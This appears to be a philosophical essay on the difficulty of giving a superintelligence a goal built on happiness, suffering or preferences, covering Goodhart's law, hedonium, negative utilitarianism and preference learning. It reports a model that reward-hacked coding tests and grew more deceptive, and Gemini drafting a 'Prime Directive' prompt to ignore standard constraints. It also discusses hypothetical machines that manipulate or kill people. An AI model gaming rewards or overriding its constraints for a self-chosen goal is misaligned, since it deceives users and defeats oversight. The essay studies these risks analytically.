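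Adding more conditions may not help. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, summarizes Bostrom's attempts to repair the goal "make us smile". A machine with that goal might paralyse our faces in a grin. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with our facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it might permanently stimulate our pleasure centres with electrodes. Asking people to rate their happiness wouldn't solve the problem either, since a machine could get everyone to say "ten" without making them feel any better.

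Smiles are good evidence of happiness because, in ordinary life, happiness causes many of them. If a machine can produce smiles more easily without making people happy, smiles stop being good evidence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tuning, Klajer and Hayot (2025) describe a real case on a small scale. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write programs that passed certain tests, and the easiest way to get a high reward was to end the program early so that every test appeared to pass. The model learned to do this and later became more willing to deceive users in other settings.

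A measure taken from the brain would be harder to fake. Muehlhauser and Helm report a theory on which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions, such as the ventral pallidum, add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that maximized this gloss could add it to everything people felt, or alter their brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt wonderful. If the engineer defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny programs and set each one's signal to the highest number it could hold. But hardly anyone thinks that a large number in a computer's memory is a pleasure merely because it functions as a program's reward.

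Even a valence meter that agreed with people's careful reports in thousands of cases would be least trustworthy in the states a machine would produce to get the highest reading. Those cases would all involve human brains in fairly ordinary states, whereas the machine would look for very strange ones. If it produced a program designed only to register bliss, nobody could check the meter's reading by asking the program.

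### How much suffering to allow

Even if the engineer solves these problems, she still has to choose *v*, which determines how much happiness makes up for suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them were in torment, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

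For each tormented mind there are almost a billion happy ones. If each happy mind has a pleasant afternoon worth 12 units for every day of torment at 2,400 units, the total is about 12 billion units of happiness to 2,400 of suffering. Even if suffering counted a thousand times as much, happiness would still be about 5,000 times greater. But someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture would prefer that the star supported nobody. Sotala and Gloor say that classical utilitarians might accept such suffering if it were unavoidable in producing even more happiness, and that people with various suffering-focused views would not.

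A small mistake about the neutral point could also be disastrous. A machine that mistook slightly unpleasant experiences for pleasant ones could fill a galaxy with them.

The goal isn't safe even if only suffering counts. Muehlhauser and Helm think that a machine designed to minimize human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly, since people who don't exist can't suffer. Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, recognizes that killing everyone painlessly seems to follow from negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering. He says it is more fruitful to work with people who love life. Tomasik adds that negative utilitarians who tried to destroy the world would almost certainly fail and would turn others against their cause. These are good reasons for people with limited power, but they wouldn't apply to a machine that nobody could stop.

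The engineer might do better not to choose an exact *v*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not rank every pair of options, and that ranges or partial orders can represent values instead of single numbers. The machine could then relieve a toothache but leave alone any choice that depended on a disputed weight for suffering. This would suit an objective subjectivist who thinks the true ranking has gaps. The machine would also give up the goal of bringing about the best experiences and make only clear improvements.

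### Is a universe of bliss a mistake?

The best-known warning about this kind of goal applies even if the machine measures experience correctly. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, a machine that maximized pleasure might use all the matter it could reach to build copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it could have. People call matter arranged this way hedonium. In Bostrom's version, the machine saves resources by leaving out memory, sensory perception and anything else it doesn't consider necessary for pleasure.

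The tiny smiley faces are a failure by the engineer's own standards, since they don't feel anything. If hedonium really feels blissful, it isn't a failure in that sense. The machine has made *G* as large as it can, and a hedonist who adds up pleasure has to rate the result above any civilization that got less pleasure from the same resources. She already has to prefer a long enough oyster life to Haydn's, and hedonium is a similar case, with an enormous number of simple but extremely happy experiences.

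Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of such outcomes to suggest that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. That seems right, but an objective subjectivist is concerned with what *is* valuable, and people can value the wrong things. She can also point out that the bliss is hard to imagine, because someone picturing the machine's work from outside sees only identical hardware. However, if she distrusts people's reactions to hedonium for this reason, she has to explain why she trusts their reactions to agony.

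Part of the horror is that the machine would kill everyone to get the matter it needs. Pearce suggests a compromise in which the machine would leave our small region of space alone and convert only lifeless matter elsewhere, which would produce very nearly as much bliss. A hedonist could also accept that hedonium would be the best outcome but deny that anyone may kill people to create it. She would then have to give the machine that prohibition separately, because it isn't part of the formula.

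Pluralists can say that hedonium lacks insight, tenderness and the experience of beauty. This changes what the machine would build, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a tiny blissful mind takes 1 unit of energy and contains 1 unit of pleasure, while a mind with a long and varied inner life takes 1,000 units of energy and contains 100 units of pleasure plus other experiences worth *g*. Since the same energy could make 1,000 tiny minds, the machine would make the varied mind only if *g* were more than 900. A pluralist therefore needs to know how much insight is worth in units of pleasure, which she found difficult to say.

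If *g* is large enough, the machine will look for the mind that can have all the valuable experiences using the fewest resources, and make as many copies of it as possible. The copies needn't understand anything, since a feeling of insight is enough, and they needn't have real friends. A pluralist who thinks variety improves a series of experiences can require each mind to have a varied life. But the machine could then give every copy the same varied life, unless she also says that the second copy is worth less than the first. That would be hard for her to say, because the second copy feels no worse, and she thinks experiences are good because of their own nature.

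*Complexity of Value* instead attributes the difficulty of specifying a goal to the number of things people value. It quotes part of William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which starts with life, consciousness and activity, then adds health, strength and pleasures. If everything on such a list matters, an engineer who leaves out any item might get a universe without it. An objective subjectivist can agree that her goal is hard to specify without agreeing that value is complicated. On the hedonist version, only one thing matters, but nobody knows how to describe it in terms a computer can use.

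### Learning what people want

An engineer could instead build a machine that tries to find out what people want and help them get it. Stuart Russell proposed in 2019 that such a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them mainly from people's behaviour. It wouldn't need to measure valence. If it was unsure whether people wanted to be turned into hedonium, it could ask them, and its uncertainty would also give it a reason to accept correction.

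But inferring what people want from their behavior requires a theory of how they choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, a rule on which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(*β*E[*U*(*c*)]). Here E[*U*(*c*)] is the satisfaction the person can expect from the choice, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. When *β* is 0, she chooses at random.

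Suppose a machine using this rule observed the cold-water experiment, in which 22 of 32 students chose to repeat the longer, more painful trial and 10 chose the shorter one. With *β* set to 1, the machine would infer that the longer trial was better by ln(22/10), or about 0.8 units, and a doctor who relied on the machine might make every procedure longer.

The machine could allow for known errors of memory, but behaviour alone doesn't reveal which choices are errors. Reversing the signs of both *β* and *U* leaves their product unchanged, so the rule predicts the same behaviour. The students' choices therefore fit the hypothesis that they prefer the longer trial and tend to choose what they prefer, but they fit equally well the absurd hypothesis that they prefer the shorter trial and tend to choose what they like least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research by Armstrong and Mindermann showing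 that a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such hypotheses.

A machine could also manipulate preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that one designed to satisfy human desires might change people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. This is the bliss loop with satisfied desires in place of pleasure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, as the exhausted labourer did, so a machine that gave her everything she asked for wouldn't help her much.

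Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal, is meant to avoid some of these problems. As Tomasik explains it in the Future of Life Institute debate, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had more positive interactions with each other, and then look for points on which they agreed. Pearce doubts that there would always be enough agreement, citing football supporters who want different teams to win. Tomasik thinks the result would probably depend on details of the procedure. He would prefer a machine that followed his own values, but he considers the proposal a reasonable compromise with people whose values differ.

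An engineer who wants a machine to satisfy preferences still has to decide whose preferences count. Lucas Perry, who hosts the debate, imagines a program whose only preference is to flip a bit back and forth, and a machine that fills the universe with such programs to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Perry thinks the example shows that preferences matter only because of how they affect experience. Tomasik gives the program's preference very little weight because its mind is so simple. He would give the same preference significant weight if the program's mind were as sophisticated as a superintelligence's, whereas an objective subjectivist would first ask whether satisfying the preference felt good.

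### Agreeing on principles instead

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks the main task is to find fair principles for AI rather than the *true* moral principles. Because people's moral beliefs vary widely, he looks for principles they could endorse on reflection despite their differences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly describes the principles that should govern assistants as the outcome of fair deliberation in society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards.

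Under these proposals, engineers can build AI systems without first settling what is good. A hedonist and a devout ascetic who disagree about the value of pleasure could agree that an AI medical assistant should relieve a patient's pain when she asks and shouldn't deceive her. If many systems each had a limited role, no single formula would control the future, so a mistake in one system would do less damage.

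An objective subjectivist might object that a fair agreement can still be wrong. If everyone negotiating thought that fish couldn't suffer, they might agree to a system that treated fish horribly. Animals and digital minds can't take part in the negotiations Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, at least at present, so someone has to represent them. Their representative will need to know whether they are conscious and what hurts them, and so will still have to answer the first two questions in the engineer's formula, though not precisely enough for a machine to maximize the result.

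Gabriel could reply that the objective subjectivist can argue for fish during the negotiations like anyone else, and that it would be worse if she imposed her view and turned out to be wrong about *v*. This is a good reply even if there is an objective ranking of experiences, because that wouldn't give any particular engineer the authority to enforce the ranking or make her likely to have found it.

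### Consciousness as a standard for other rules

Tuning and colleagues give consciousness a less direct role. They argue that any fixed set of rules for a superintelligence will become outdated as technology changes, so developers need a principle for choosing and revising the rules. They call this a "meta-heuristic" and compare it to the intentions of legislators, which judges consult when a law is unclear. The principle they propose is to protect conscious experience, though they admit this isn't sufficient, because people also want to be happy and discover things.

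Their main argument is that a goal makes sense only if someone can tell whether it has been achieved, which requires observation, and that observation always comes down to some kind of conscious state. But a thermostat can detect whether a room is warm or cold without feeling anything. Even if every goal did require a conscious observer, it wouldn't follow that consciousness is what makes the goal worth achieving, just as a gardener who needs eyesight to check on her roses doesn't grow them for the sake of her eyesight.

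Their principle also doesn't rank experiences. A machine that protected only consciousness might keep someone in agony alive for as long as possible.

### What language models answer

Another recent idea is to let AI systems work out for themselves what matters. In 2025, a contributor to an online forum put the question to free versions of several language models, such as Gemini and Grok. Most of the prompts asked the model to act as a rational, unbiased thinker who questions every assumption, and then to consider what matters most. The experiment was small, with about 20 to 30 prompts and answers.

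In response to the longer prompts, the models consistently named consciousness, suffering and wellbeing. When asked simply "Does anything matter?", they tended to give nihilistic or existentialist answers. They also produced detailed arguments for nihilism on request. When the experimenter asked for the view of an average philosopher, the models gave more prominence to virtue and justice.

The experimenter considered several explanations for the models' answers. Companies train their models to be helpful and harmless, which might have led them to express concern about suffering. But a version of Mistral with much weaker ethical training, which would give instructions for building a bomb, gave much the same answers. The request to be rational might have encouraged consequentialist answers, or the models might have been averaging the moral philosophy in their training data. The experimenter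 thought it most plausible that the models had, to some extent, reached these conclusions by reasoning about the world, but acknowledged that ruling out an effect of the companies' training would require testing models without it.

That conclusion is premature. All these models learned from human writing, in which people often complain about pain and philosophers have discussed it for thousands of years. Models that learned from similar texts tend to give similar answers whether or not the answers are true, just as ten copies of a newspaper aren't ten independent reports. The difference between the long and short prompts also suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

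One exchange with Gemini shows how risky it would be to act on such answers. The experimenter asked it to write a prompt that would elicit unbiased moral reasoning. To illustrate how the result could be used, Gemini supposed that the conclusion was to minimize unchosen suffering. It then drafted an instruction to make this the model's "Prime Directive" and to ignore standard constraints that conflicted with it. When the experimenter used Gemini's prompt, the conclusion was instead to preserve and optimize consciousness. If a powerful machine pursued these goals, they could have opposite consequences, since the surest way to minimize suffering might be to preserve no consciousness.

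### Would a machine discover that suffering is bad?

Rawlette and Sinhababu think that people learn that pain is bad by feeling it and attending to what it is like. On their view, a machine that felt nothing would lack this evidence, however intelligent it was. So even if suffering is objectively bad, the machine might not discover this through intelligence alone, the way it could discover new truths in mathematics. It could still read what people have written about pain, and it might accept their testimony, as a blind person accepts that tomatoes are red. But it would also read Korsgaard, Street and many others who deny that pain is bad independently of our attitudes.

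Pearce accepts this consequence. He thinks an unfeeling computer would be "invincibly ignorant" about pleasure and pain, and could fill the cosmos with bliss or misery without understanding what it was doing. So the realists who are most confident that suffering is bad have little reason to expect an unfeeling machine to discover this. Those who think we can know moral truths by reasoning alone could be more hopeful, but they would need a different argument that pain is bad.

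A conscious machine that could suffer would have the same evidence that its own suffering is bad as a person with a kidney stone has. It would still need some reason to think that other beings' suffering mattered, and egoists have suffered without coming to believe this.

### Would it care?

In the debate, Pearce argues that someone unmoved by another's agony, such as a psychopath, fails to appreciate the other person's perspective. If their minds could merge, he says, the psychopath would share the victim's agony and couldn't regard it as good. Tomasik replies that this depends on how we connect the minds. If we linked one person's suffering to the other's pleasure, the second person would think the suffering was good. He also thinks a psychopath can correctly predict other people's feelings and not care about them.

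Sprigge's claim that goodness is "magnetic" for the will supports Pearce, because it implies that a machine completely indifferent to suffering wouldn't fully believe it was bad. But this only sets a stricter standard for believing that suffering is bad, without making intelligent machines any less likely to be indifferent to it. Tomasik notes that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could have a sophisticated model of human emotions. It could use the model to predict exactly when someone would scream, whether or not Pearce would call this understanding.

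Even a machine that knows what its designers meant might not do it. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, considers the objection that a clever enough AI would realize that nobody wanted paralysed smiles. The answer is that it would realize this, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers had in mind. A human employee would usually correct the mistake because she wants to please her employer or cares about the people involved, and the machine would need a similar motive to do the same.

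One reply is that programmers can't specify a complicated goal in advance, so a machine will have to learn its goals, and that learning them means reasoning about what they ought to be. This is more promising, because a machine still working out what to aim at might be open to moral arguments. But it could instead learn its goals from its trainers' approval, and then it would be reasoning about what its trainers will approve of, not what is good. Its designers would have to build it so that its conclusions about what is good affected what it tried to do.

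Perry asks whether there could be a mind devoted to maximizing its own suffering, and Pearce struggles to imagine one. Tomasik thinks one part of a mind could register suffering while another part sought more of it, and that we don't find such creatures in nature because they wouldn't survive for long. Engineers could presumably build one, though, since a machine doesn't have to evolve. Although Pearce believes that agony is objectively bad, he calls it "extremely unlikely" that a superintelligence would come to endorse one's own values.
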